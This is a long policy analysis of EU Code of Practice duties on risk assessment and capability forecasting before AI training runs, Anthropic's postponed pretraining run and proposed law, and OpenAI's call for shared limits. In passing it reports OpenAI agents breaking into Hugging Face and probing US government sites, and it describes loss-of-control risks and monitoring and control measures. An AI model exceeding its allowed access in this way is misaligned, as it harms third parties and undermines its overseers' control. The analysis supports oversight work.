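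In effect, the developer would make a series of short forecasts. This is much easier than forecasting a whole run in advance, because the developer can test the unfinished model and only has to predict the next step. With fourfold milestones, each forecast would cover at most a fourfold rise in compute. But the first of these forecasts comes after training has started, when stopping already costs money.

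### The final text

*Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025), an unofficial online edition run by a vice-chair of one of the drafting groups, dates the final version of the Code to 10 July 2025. That version no longer includes the measure on planning. In *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues instead ask developers to run "lighter-touch" tests at "appropriate trigger points" throughout a model's lifecycle.

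Developers choose their own trigger points, which can be based on time, training compute, stage of development, or changes in who can use the model and what tools it has. The tests can be automated and do not have to meet the Code's standards for full evaluations. If the results are worrying, the developer should look more closely or do a full assessment. Otherwise, a full assessment is required only before the model goes on the market and after certain later changes.

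A good argument for light tests is that a quick automated check avoids much of the burden that led Anthropic to abandon its three-month interval. Trigger points based on access are also valuable because they let a developer test a model before its own staff start using it.

But the final text no longer suggests any interval. A developer could set its first trigger point at the end of pretraining, although it would have to justify this in its framework, which the AI Office (the part of the Commission that supervises these models) can read without redactions. The third draft also required developers to fix their milestones before training. In the final text, the trigger points are part of the framework, which a developer may confirm after training has begun.

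Several parts of the final text still require developers to look ahead. In their frameworks, developers must estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier they have already reached. They must consider the "current and expected capabilities" of their models when deciding which attackers their security should be able to resist. They must also review their frameworks at least once a year, taking into account how they expect to develop models over the next 12 months.

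The report that a developer files before releasing a model comes closest to an early warning about the next one. In it, the developer describes how it plans to develop the model further over the next six months and how more advanced models may differ in abilities and tendencies. If a company releases a model in January and starts its next pretraining run in April, the AI Office should have read something about the successor before that run begins. But the description only has to be "high-level", so it can leave out test scores and probabilities.

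### Why the check disappeared

The drafters explained some of their reasons in notes to the third draft. They had removed overlaps between commitments and linked the framework's deadline to the notice that the Act already requires. They had added new kinds of milestones so that the Code would not go out of date as training methods changed. They had also dropped a fixed six-month cycle of repeat tests to avoid unnecessary work. They cited feedback from the 336 responses to the second draft but did not name the people or organisations behind each change.

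The first draft required the safety report for the AI Office to match the one that a company used internally when deciding whether to develop or deploy a model. According to a note in the second draft, some respondents called this onerous and warned that legal departments might insist on strict approval before letting staff research systemic risks. The drafters removed the requirement. The same problem could affect forecasts, since employees may write fewer frank predictions if they expect a regulator to read them.

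The final chapter has no notes of this kind, so it is less clear why the drafters dropped the duty to begin assessing risks during planning. Industry respondents to the third draft complained that the commitments for the most advanced models were long and overlapping, citing the one on assessment during development as one example. This would explain why the drafters merged some measures, but not why they removed a duty only a few lines long.

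The Act's scope may be a better explanation. The drafters wrote that the Act's provisions were their main guide to what the Code could cover. Eight days after the final text appeared, the Commission published guidelines under which a model's lifecycle begins with the start of the large pretraining run. On this view, a duty to assess risks during planning would have applied before there was any model to regulate.

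*The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, called the final text "very comprehensive" and said it covered the entire cycle of risk management. That is fair for the period between the start of training and release, where the Code requires more than any of the American state laws, but it somewhat overstates how well the Code covers the decision to start a training run.

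### How the deadlines work in practice

Suppose a developer learns on 10 January 2027 that a run starting on 1 March will use 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. It must notify the Commission without delay, and by 24 January at the latest. If it has signed the Code, it must confirm its framework within four weeks of giving notice, so by 21 February at the latest. It then has five business days to give the AI Office access, so the office should have the framework by 26 February, three days before the run.

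The timing is much less favourable if the developer leaves its estimate to the last moment. The guidelines only call for an estimate before the run starts, so a company that decided quickly could make its estimate as late as 28 February.

| | Developer learns on 10 January | Developer learns on 28 February |
|---|---|---|
| Last day to give notice | 24 January | 14 March |
| Last day to confirm the framework | 21 February | 11 April |
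| Run starts | 1 March | 1 March |
| Model passes 10²⁵ FLOP | 3 March | 3 March |
| Run ends | 29 March | 29 March |

In the second case, the developer could give notice halfway through the run and confirm its framework almost two weeks after the run had finished. The two periods add up to six weeks, so the deadlines guarantee a framework before training only if the developer learns about the threshold at least that far in advance. Most frontier developers plan further ahead than that. The Act's words "without delay" also give the Commission grounds to object if a company waits the full two weeks without a good reason.

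The deadline for the framework changes little for established companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which already have safety frameworks and can use a suitable one for each new model. It matters more for a company training its first large model.

Even in the first case, the AI Office would have only partial information on 1 March. It would know the planned compute, the developer's risk tiers and when the developer expects to pass them, but it might not have a prediction for this particular model, such as the list of expected dangerous abilities that the UK government suggested in 2023. The AI Office encourages "close informal cooperation" during training, so a developer may offer such information, but it can also decline.

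### Can Measure 4.2 stop a run that has not begun?

Measure 4.2 is the strictest rule in the final text. A signatory may proceed with "the development, the making available on the market, and/or the use" of a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable, or the signatory can reasonably foresee that they soon will be, it must take measures to make them acceptable before it proceeds. These measures include adding safeguards, keeping the model off the market and assessing the risks again.

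The developer decides this using its own criteria. For each main type of risk, it defines measurable tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached. It must also leave a safety margin for possible errors, such as tests that failed to reveal everything a model can do. In setting the margin, it should consider how accurate similar assessments have been, so a developer with a poor record of judging its models should leave a wider one.

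A developer might have a model just below its tier for dangerous cyberattacks, have no safeguards for that tier, and plan to train a new model with ten times the compute. On a broad reading of Measure 4.2, this developer can foresee that the risk will soon be unacceptable, so it must have safeguards ready before it starts training. The introduction to the chapter by Samwald and colleagues gives some support to this reading, because in it signatories agree to interpret every measure in light of its purpose and recognise the importance of the precautionary principle where scientific data are incomplete.

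On a narrow reading, the measure does not apply before training, because it concerns the risks from "the model", whose lifecycle has not begun. The developer could therefore begin training, test the unfinished model at its first trigger point and stop if the results were bad.

The narrow reading will probably prevail in practice, whichever reading a court would prefer. Measure 4.2 depends on a determination about risk, and now that the drafters have removed the measure on planning, the Code does not clearly require anyone to make that determination before a pretraining run. A developer that has not assessed the planned model has no finding that would prevent it from training the model.

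The answer is different for post-training. The guidelines count everything a developer does to a model after the large pretraining run as part of the same lifecycle. A company planning a large reinforcement learning run on a pretrained model already has a model it can test, so Measure 4.2 applies. A signatory that expected the run to make the risk unacceptable would have to add safeguards or hold the run back. OpenAI held back such a run in August 2026. The Code's coverage of post-training is important because gains in ability increasingly come from it.

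These decisions don't require the AI Office's approval. The developer's report on the model must explain how it decided to proceed with development, but the report is due only before the model goes on the market. By then, the office can object to the release but can no longer prevent the training.

### Signatories and enforcement

By 30 July 2025, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI had committed to signing the Code and Meta had refused, according to *General-Purpose AI Code Of Practice (Working Groups 2, 3)*, a summary by an organisation that took part in the drafting. The trade news site PPC Land also reported Meta's refusal. The Code therefore covers the three companies whose own frameworks rely most on forecasts or early warnings. The final Code had no clause on assessment before training, and two months after it appeared, Google DeepMind removed such a clause from its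 own framework, though there is no evidence that the Code influenced this decision.

A company that refuses to sign, such as Meta, still has to obey the Act. It must give notice of a training run that will pass the threshold and assess the risks of the resulting model. The Commission expects such companies to show that their own methods are adequate, for example by comparing them with the Code measure by measure, and warns that they may receive more requests for information and model access. The Commission will therefore judge every company against the Code, but a company that hasn't signed has not promised to stop development under Measure 4.2.

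The Act's duties for these models began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. During the first year, the AI Office offered to treat signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith. Companies have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply.

The Commission can now demand information, test models itself, require safeguards and order a company to recall a model from the market. It can also impose fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can still fine a company that has signed the Code, but it may reduce the amount if the company has kept its commitments.

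The guidelines do not list a power to forbid a training run. The Commission could use a notice to start asking questions before or during the run, and the answers might lead a developer to add safeguards. According to the European Commission's advice to developers, companies send their documents through a confidential platform, so outsiders would probably not hear about these exchanges.

The duty to give notice is the easiest of the early duties to enforce. Officials can compare a model's compute with the threshold, and the date of the notice with the start of the run. If a company does not notify the Commission, the Commission can fine it and classify the model as a systemic risk on its own initiative. A fine for failing to assess risks before the run would be much harder to defend, because the company could reply that the final Code dropped this requirement, which was in the second draft.

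## The EU requirement to estimate when the next risk tier will be reached

The final version of the EU's Code of Practice requires companies that sign it to estimate, in their safety frameworks, when they will have a model in a higher risk tier than any they have now. It does not require a separate risk assessment before training. Companies can base their estimates partly on forecasts made with other companies, an idea that signatories discussed with the AI Office in March 2026.

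### What a developer must estimate

Measure 1.1(2)(c) of the safety chapter by Samwald and colleagues requires a developer to estimate, for each risk it has divided into tiers, when it reasonably foresees having a model that exceeds the highest tier its existing models have reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution. The developer must justify the estimate and explain its assumptions and uncertainties.

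The Code requires tiers for four risks: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. For each risk, a developer must define at least one tier that its model has not reached, so the developer should always have at least four estimates.

The developer must estimate when it will have a model that reaches the next risk tier, whether or not it plans to release that model. This is more useful than a forecast of the release date, since a company may use a model internally before releasing it. But a model exists only once training is under way, so the estimated date falls after the decision to start the training run.

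### An invented example

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows how a company might set out such an estimate. METR wrote it in the voice of a hypothetical developer and notes that it may not comply fully with the Code. Its section on timelines has blank spaces for the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles, the justification, the assumptions and the uncertainties.

METR's example of a cyber tier is a model that succeeds half the time at hacking challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. Suppose that on 1 January 2027 a company's best model can do this only with two-hour challenges. The length of the challenges must then double twice, from two hours to four and from four to eight. From its past models, the company expects each doubling to take five months. It sees a 10% chance that doublings will take three months or less, and a 10% chance that they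 will take nine months or more. All the figures in this estimate, apart from METR's eight hours, are invented:

| Percentile | Time per doubling | Time to reach the tier | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 3 months | 6 months | 1 July 2027 |
| 50th | 5 months | 10 months | 1 November 2027 |
| 90th | 9 months | 18 months | 1 July 2028 |

The company would justify these dates with its past test results. It would mainly assume that progress continues at a similar pace, and it would have to acknowledge that a new training method could lead to a risk tier being reached earlier than estimated.

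Such an estimate can show whether safeguards will be ready in time. Before developing a model in this tier, the company in METR's example needs security that stops most attackers from stealing it. If that security takes 12 months to build, it will probably be late, because the company has an even chance of reaching the tier within ten months. The company could hire more security staff now or plan to postpone a training run. The Code requires frameworks to describe in general terms which safeguards each tier needs, but not how long they will take to build, so the AI Office would have to ask the company for that information.

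### What changed after the second draft

The forecasting measure in the second draft, from December 2024, covered every tier that the developer had not yet reached, whereas the final text covers only the next one. Developers would also have described intermediate milestones, such as a change in a test score that they expected to see before a model reached a tier. The drafters suggested measuring compliance by the share of unreached tiers that had an estimate, with a target of 100%, but a company could have met that target with very poor estimates.

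Losing the milestones matters more, because without them a forecast is harder to check until the model has reached the tier. In the invented example, the company could have named four-hour challenges as a milestone and expected to reach it around 1 June 2027. If a model reached it in March, the AI Office would know that the November date was probably too late and would still have months to act.

Requiring an estimate only for the next tier is easier to defend, since a date for a distant tier may be little more than a guess. But a single large training run could take a developer past two tiers. A developer whose best model is in tier 1 only has to estimate when it will exceed that tier, and that date would be the same whether the new model reached tier 2 or tier 3.

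The second draft asked for "best-effort" estimates and their uncertainty, but did not explicitly require a justification. The final text does, so officials can question the reasoning behind an estimate before anyone knows whether it was right. The final text also adds the option of using joint forecasts and a duty to collect evidence for the estimates.

### Monitoring and the six-month outlook

Developers must use their best efforts to gather information for these estimates by monitoring models they have already released. They might collect feedback from users, pay people to find flaws, or support outside researchers. This monitoring may reveal that a model can do more than its developer's tests showed, and that the company is therefore closer to the next tier than it thought. Monitoring is much less informative about a planned model that will use a new training method. For that, the Code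 lists forecasts of general trends in algorithms, computing, data and energy as one of several methods a developer can choose.

The six-month outlook, part of the Model Report that a developer gives the AI Office when it puts a model on the market, covers future models in more detail. The developer must describe the techniques and assets it will use to improve the model over the next six months, including any use of other AI systems. It must also describe how future versions and more advanced models may differ in abilities and tendencies, and what new safeguards it intends to add. A separate measure requires information about discoveries that materially change the risks, such as scaling laws that suggest new ways to make models more capable.

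The AI Office can compare the outlook with the timeline. If the company in the example described a much larger reinforcement learning run planned for the spring, but its median estimate for reaching the next cyber tier was still 1 November, an official could ask whether the estimate took that run into account.

Developers must update the report on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. One exception applies if the released model's abilities, tendencies and access to tools have not changed. A company could therefore leave its released model unchanged for nine months while it trains a successor, and the AI Office would have no current outlook for the last three. The timelines are in the framework, which the developer must keep up to date. Each update to the framework needs a changelog, so a company that changes a date must record the change and explain it.

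### Pooling forecasts

On 27 March 2026, the Code's Signatory Taskforce, where signatories and the AI Office discuss how to apply the Code, considered joint forecasting. According to the European Commission's account, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make and combine predictions, gave a presentation. The idea was that signatories would answer a set of questions once or twice a year and their answers would be pooled anonymously. Signatories raised questions about compliance.

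The Code's wording suggests that taking part in a joint forecast would not be enough to comply. A developer's estimates "may take into account" forecasts produced with other providers, but they must still be about its own models and come with its own justification.

Pooling also requires companies to answer the same question, but their tiers differ. METR's example tier depends on how long a challenge would take a human, while the highest of OpenAI's three cyber tiers depends on whether a model can attack hardened systems by itself, so an average of dates for "the next tier" would mean very little. The second draft called for tiers on a fixed scale that was comparable across companies where possible, but the final measure on tiers has no such wording. A joint survey would need its own defined events, and each company would then have to relate the results to its own tiers.

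Another problem is that an average can hide the company that is furthest ahead. Suppose five companies estimate the chance that they will have a certain dangerous model within a year, and answer 10%, 10%, 15%, 15% and 90%. (These figures are also invented.) The median is 15% and the mean 28%, which both look fairly reassuring. But if the five chances are independent, the probability that at least one company will have the model is

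1 − (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.85 × 0.85 × 0.1) ≈ 94%

A government preparing for the first such model needs that last figure. The survey could publish the full spread of answers, though with so few companies, people might guess who gave the highest one. It could also ask when the first company will have such a model. Averaging the answers would then make more sense, but companies would need to know how far along their rivals are. The AI Office is better placed than the public because it can also read each signatory's own estimate.

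Companies may answer more frankly if rivals and investors can't trace a prediction to them, and pooling the answers may reduce the competition law problems that Belfield saw in private exchanges between rivals. The pooled forecast could also affect decisions about training. For example, Anthropic has promised to delay when it is clearly ahead, and the forecast could provide some of the evidence about competitors needed to judge whether it is.

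The AI Office does not appear to have announced a decision on joint forecasting since. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* reports that the Taskforce's next meeting, on 17 July, covered other subjects. The AI Office explained how data on the use of released models can support monitoring. It also said that companies should use "marginal-risk" clauses, which let them respond to careless competitors, only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the office gave the AI Act's Advisory Forum its own review of AI capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research.

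### What the public can see

Signatories must give the AI Office their full frameworks, but they only have to publish a summary, and only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. They can remove sensitive commercial information from the summary. A forecast of when a company will have a much more capable model is an obvious candidate for removal, since it could help rivals plan and might move a listed company's share price.

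OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the public summary of its EU framework, contains no timelines. OpenAI may well have given them to the AI Office, but the public cannot tell whether it did or what dates it gave.

The summary also shows why estimates need regular updating. Its highest cyber tier is worded almost exactly like the Critical level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and OpenAI decided in September that GPT-6 Astra had reached that level. If Astra is also in the top EU tier, OpenAI needs to define a fourth tier and estimate when it will reach that tier. The summary includes a heading for harmful manipulation among the risk tiers but defines no levels for it, so OpenAI can't estimate when the next one will be reached. OpenAI calls its approach to this risk exploratory.

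Anthropic has said that the frameworks required by the Code build on its own Responsible Scaling Policy. The Code's requirement to estimate timelines goes further than that policy, which no longer includes a general duty to forecast. If Anthropic's EU framework uses the policy's threshold for AI-accelerated research as a tier, the AI Office should have an estimate of when its models will reach that threshold. The company left this estimate out of its November filing.

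### How much the estimate helps with a training decision

The estimate describes a company's progress rather than any particular training run. In the invented example, the median date for the next cyber tier is 1 November 2027. If the company needs three months to train and refine a model, a run that starts around 1 August is a likely candidate to reach that tier. But the company might start one run in May and another in August, and the timeline alone would not show which it expected to reach the tier. To find out, the AI Office would need the planned compute, data and methods for each. It could get the compute from the notice that the AI Act requires for large runs, and perhaps some of the rest from the six-month outlook.

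A company can also make its forecast look better by setting a very high threshold for the next tier. The estimated date will then be far off, even if the company's models become much more dangerous before it. Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* that the AI Office has little power over the definitions it must enforce, which are hard to compare between companies. Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would make companies' choices visible without dictating them. Applied to tiers, this would help outsiders see whether a distant date reflected slow progress or a high threshold.

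The Code also does not specify who should make the estimate. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (European Commission, October 2026) explains how companies should divide responsibility for managing risk, but it concerns a different commitment. The Code recommends that larger companies have an executive who supports and monitors risk management and does not also run research or product development. That independence would help if research leaders were tempted to give a reassuring date. However, the researchers know most about the next training run, so a good estimate needs their help.

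A company faces no penalty for an estimate that turns out to be wrong. The Code has no minimum standard of precision, and signatories agreed that the AI Office will treat information about their future plans as "subject to change". A company could give a range from three months to five years and be right almost whatever happened, although it would have to justify such a wide range. Punishing honest mistakes would probably lead companies to protect themselves with even wider ranges.

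The AI Office could still give companies a reason to estimate accurately by keeping their old estimates and comparing them with the dates when their models reached each tier. If a company's models had repeatedly reached tiers earlier than it predicted, the office could use that record to argue for a wider safety margin before the company's next model.

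## Anthropic's postponed training run and proposed law of November 2026

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January. OpenAI had paused training twice that year, each time after its agents had misbehaved. Anthropic said that no incident had prompted its decision, and it postponed the run before it began, as Shevlane and colleagues had recommended in 2023. The announcement appeared in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), an essay by the company's chief executive that also outlined a US law. The law would require companies to assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model, and would let the government block the run.

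### What Anthropic postponed

The decision takes up one paragraph of the essay, which StanislavKrym (2026) reproduced in the LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Anthropic had decided that the next generation of models would require "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time". It therefore delayed pretraining by at least six weeks, mainly to better secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably the model behaves as people intend. Six weeks is longer than the 28 days that the example run of 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP would take on 100,000 chips.

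Anthropic may wait longer "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January", according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). The company does not appear to have published a test for satisfactory progress, so outsiders will struggle to tell whether it has met its own standard.

CyberScoop described the decision as a pause in releasing Anthropic's latest model. Amodei said the release pause was a separate step, one of several delays at different stages.

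| What Anthropic delayed | Stage | Length | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of the next model | Before training | At least six weeks | Better weight security and alignment |
| Full internal use of a frontier model | After training | Not stated | More testing, stronger monitoring and controls |
| General release of new frontier models | Before release | Until the misuse filters improve | Better detection of dangerous requests |
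| Use of each new frontier model to improve later ones | After training | 14 days, as an experiment | A first step toward limiting self-improvement |

Anthropic also plans to move more than 100 additional engineers to its safety team, as Deutscher (2026) reported in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic's internal safety efforts*. It is replacing software from outside suppliers with its own code to make its model weights harder to steal. In September, Fortune (2026) had already reported that about 150 product engineers, apparently at Anthropic, had been moving to security work since April.

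*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes Anthropic as delaying one training run while continuing other research and development. One LessWrong reader wondered whether the company had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent these weeks on post-training anyway. Outsiders cannot rule this out, but Shevlane and colleagues had advised developers to keep other useful work ready for idle chips, so using the chips would not prove that the delay was a sham. Anthropic has also given outside evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture "employee-like access", which should let them see whether a large pretraining run has started.

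### Whether a forecast drove the decision

Amodei's wording fits a decision based on a general standard, under which any training run for the next generation had to wait until security and alignment were good enough. His paragraph on the delay contains no predicted ability, probability or capability threshold. If Anthropic had based its decision on a forecast, a reassuring prediction would have let the run start in November.

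The standard implies that Anthropic expects the next generation of models to be more dangerous, since it would otherwise have little reason to demand better protection for them. But any developer expects this when it trains a more powerful model, and the expectation is too general to compare with later test results.

Anthropic had more specific expectations that autumn. On 10 November, it said that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research because of what it expected from future models, and it had shown forecasts of one such model's metrics to METR. In September, Amodei (2026) had also made a prediction about the industry in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, where he worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That would be between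 March and September 2027, when a model that Anthropic starts pretraining in January could well be in use. Amodei did not mention any of these forecasts in his paragraph on the delay. They may have influenced the decision, but there is no public evidence that they did.

An incident at a rival had helped persuade Amodei that the industry should slow down, even if nothing at Anthropic prompted this delay. In September, he gave two reasons: AI was speeding up AI research, and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He urged every frontier company to act as if the break-in had happened to it.

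Anthropic's position had changed since the summer. When OpenAI paused some of its training in August, Anthropic saw no need to do the same (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). Without a published forecast or standard, outsiders cannot tell under what conditions Anthropic would have started the run in November.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who cofounded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, had raised this problem about earlier slowdowns, telling Fortune that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". A published standard would have helped here even without a forecast. For example, Anthropic could have named the kinds of attacker its security must be able to withstand before pretraining begins, and asked its embedded evaluators to confirm that it met that standard.

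### Six weeks, or two to three days

Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese developers. Six weeks is half of a three-month lead over an American rival, and roughly an eighth to a quarter of a 6-to-12-month lead over Chinese developers.

The AI Futures Project reached a very different result. Its model of AI progress implies that the six-week delay pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, about 5% to 7% of the delay. The estimate assumes that research and development continue during the delay. Lifland thinks the model understates the effect, but only slightly.

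Both figures can be right, because Amodei was describing how far one model slips against its competitors, while the AI Futures Project estimated when AI in general becomes dangerous. A model that starts training later also benefits from six more weeks of research. Suppose that algorithmic efficiency triples in a year, as in the example in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. In six weeks it grows by a factor of

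3^(42/365) ≈ 1.13

so a January run with the same chips and running time would have about 13% more effective compute than the November run. If progress were fast enough to meet the policy's threshold for AI-accelerated research, with algorithms improving 27-fold in a year, the gain would be about 46%. The model would arrive later but would be more capable.

Epoch AI found that final training runs made up a small share of research computing at other companies. If the same is true at Anthropic, the company postponed only a small part of its research computing and could use the chips for something else. The delay would set Anthropic back further if it had been counting on the new model to speed up its research, since that help would also come six weeks late.

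Two to three days is a useful estimate of how much the delay slows AI development, but it leaves out the benefit of what Anthropic wanted the time for. The delay may do a lot of good if the company uses the six weeks to stop spies from stealing the model, even if dangerous capabilities arrive on almost the same date. It will have achieved very little if security is no better in January.

Ortutay reported that Anthropic's shares, which had begun trading on 19 November, rose by 15.9% on the day of the announcement. Other news may have affected the price, but shareholders did not appear to expect the delay to seriously harm the company's business.

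### What the proposed law would require before training

Amodei's outline has five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on self-improvement, and powers to slow development at the frontier. The first would require companies to complete a risk assessment covering alignment, monitoring and security "each time they commence training or internal deployment of a new frontier model".

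The outline does not explicitly require a forecast of capabilities. A company can examine its security and monitoring before a run without predicting the model's test scores. But it could hardly judge whether its security was good enough without some idea of how much spies or criminals would want the model, so an honest assessment would include at least a rough forecast.

The word "commence" leaves the deadline unclear. A company that finished its assessment on the morning of the run could claim to have complied, although no outsider would have had time to read it. Congress would also have to decide whether a large reinforcement learning run on an existing model counts as training a new one. If it does not, the law would not cover runs like the one OpenAI held back in August.

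The government could block releases, internal deployments and training that present an unacceptable risk to the public. Amodei wants a "well-defined administrative process" to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. According to CyberScoop, he suggested that Congress could give this authority to the federal Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, apparently the new name of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

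This power would be weaker than a training licence, because a company could apparently start training unless the authority objected. If officials first heard of the example run on the day it began and took five weeks to decide, the model would already be finished. To stop a run in time, they would need advance notice or the power to suspend training during a review.

Amodei also wrote of blocking the training of models that "reach certain capability thresholds" without matching improvements in safety. Officials can't test a model before it is trained, so to stop training from starting, they would have to rely on a forecast that the model will cross the threshold. They could instead halt the run once tests show that the partly trained model has crossed it. That would give them much better evidence, but by then the company would have spent much of the money and a dangerous model would exist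 on its servers.

Security is easier to judge in advance. Amodei suggested that auditors simulate cyberattacks to test how well a company protects its weights, and they could do this before a run. If the auditors broke in, officials would have a strong reason to make the company wait, whereas they would find it much harder to defend a refusal based on a disputed prediction. The embedded evaluators could help with alignment, since Amodei wanted them to examine training methods as well as finished models.

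The speed limit applies after training. For perhaps 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve its successors, and an agency could lengthen the wait substantially. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) explains that Anthropic's 14-day wait is a voluntary trial of the same idea. A company can comply by counting the days, without forecasting anything. The AI Futures Project estimates that the longer wait would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, generously assuming that it covered every incremental improvement from January 2027. The 14-day wait, if kept up throughout, would delay it by about two weeks. Both delays are longer than the delay from postponing one run, presumably because the wait would recur with each new model.

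### From checks at release to checks on training

Most American proposals in 2026, such as Trump's June order, put the main check at release. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had "long advocated" risk assessments for commercially released models, and the framework the company published in June also applied at release.

Amodei had already argued in a June essay that Claude Mythos Preview showed AI models were now tools of "global and national strategic consequence" because of what they could do in cybersecurity. He thought biological risks might soon follow, with serious risks from AI autonomy perhaps soon after.

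A check at release lets officials test a finished model. But it would not have addressed Anthropic's main reasons for postponing its run, because a model can be stolen or misbehave before release.

Anthropic's position on state laws also appears to have changed. In October, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discussed a leaked draft bill from the company and described it as a variation on the FRONTIER Act. Mowshowitz did not think the bill was clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. In November, Amodei wrote that a federal law should be "primarily a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas. Under that approach, California or New York could still adopt a stricter rule on training.

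### Capping research compute instead

Lifland supports the proposed risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators. He also thinks the government should be able to block training, because the alternative is to trust companies to weigh the public's interests against their own. But the AI Futures Project would rather slow development by capping companies' compute for AI research than by judging the safety of each run.

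Lifland's main doubt about such judgements is that they will be disputed, which he thinks would "seem intractable to avoid, given the current state of the science of risk assessment". Officials could enforce a cap on research computing just by measuring how much a company uses, without predicting what any model will do. A cap would also cover the trial runs and experiments that continue when a company postpones pretraining.

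In the simple model Cotra used, halving the compute for experiments would cut research output by about 29%, and a company would need twice as much labour to make up the loss. AI agents might supply that labour, so the cap would have to cover the compute they use as well.

Amodei is open to both approaches but more "enthusiastic" about blocking unsafe training, because it gives companies a reason to build safer models. A cap lacks this advantage because it would hold back careful and careless companies equally. A cap could also slow safety research. The law could exempt that research, but officials would then have to decide which experiments qualified. The case for a cap is strongest while risk assessments are poor, and would weaken if officials learned to tell a safe planned run from a dangerous one.

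The two sides also disagree about how much time is needed. Lifland thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slower development, far longer than the US lead over China. He therefore thinks it will probably require an international agreement. His group would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the group would resume research as slowly as possible without losing. Amodei considers a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

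A risk assessment before each run makes most sense if Amodei is right that the danger depends heavily on how carefully a developer works, because some planned runs would then be acceptable and others would not. If nobody yet knows how to make a sufficiently advanced model safe, an honest assessor would reach the same conclusion about every run meant to produce one, and a general limit would be simpler.

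### Objections to Anthropic's role

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that careful work is enough. He summarises Amodei's view as being that "operational excellence", with a moderate amount of caution, can reduce the risks to an acceptable level. He accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate" for what is coming. He also objects to the company's strategy of leading the industry so that others copy its safety practices, because it encourages them to race toward superintelligence too. He is closer to Amodei on the law, agreeing that states should keep their powers over frontier AI and that complying with regulation should not protect a company from being sued for harm.

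The political objection is that Anthropic is trying to write rules that suit itself. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has accused the company of "regulatory capture". The charge has some merit, because an established company can afford assessments, audits and evaluators more easily than a new one, and a rule that blocks training runs could protect whichever company is ahead when it takes effect. The leaked draft bill gives critics another reason for suspicion, because it would have replaced many state laws with one federal law.

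The November plan fits the charge less well. A company that wanted regulation for its own protection would probably ask Congress to override stricter state laws and limit its liability, and Amodei opposed both. His proposed law would also let the government stop Anthropic's own training runs. Whether it would keep out competitors would depend largely on where Congress set the threshold for a frontier model. The threshold also determined how much the 2023 licensing proposals would have burdened small companies.

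The plan's prospects are uncertain. Trump said in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", as Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*. Democrats won a House majority in November, and their leader there, Hakeem Jeffries, had said that regulating AI would be a top priority. Congress would need a two-thirds majority in each chamber to override a veto by Trump.

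### OpenAI's proposal for shared limits

A few hours after Amodei's essay, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, signed by its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman. The statement supports building smarter AI but calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. A company would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved.

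As a shared measure of progress, OpenAI suggests perplexity, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Perplexity is another way of expressing a language model's loss:

perplexity = eᴸ

where L is the average loss per token. A perplexity of 7 means that the model is on average as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing between seven equally likely ones. Suppose that a model has a loss of 2.0, of which 1.5 is the floor that no amount of compute can remove. With the scaling law used earlier (b = 0.05), ten times the compute would reduce the loss to about 1.95 and the perplexity from 7.4 to 7.0. (These figures are invented.)

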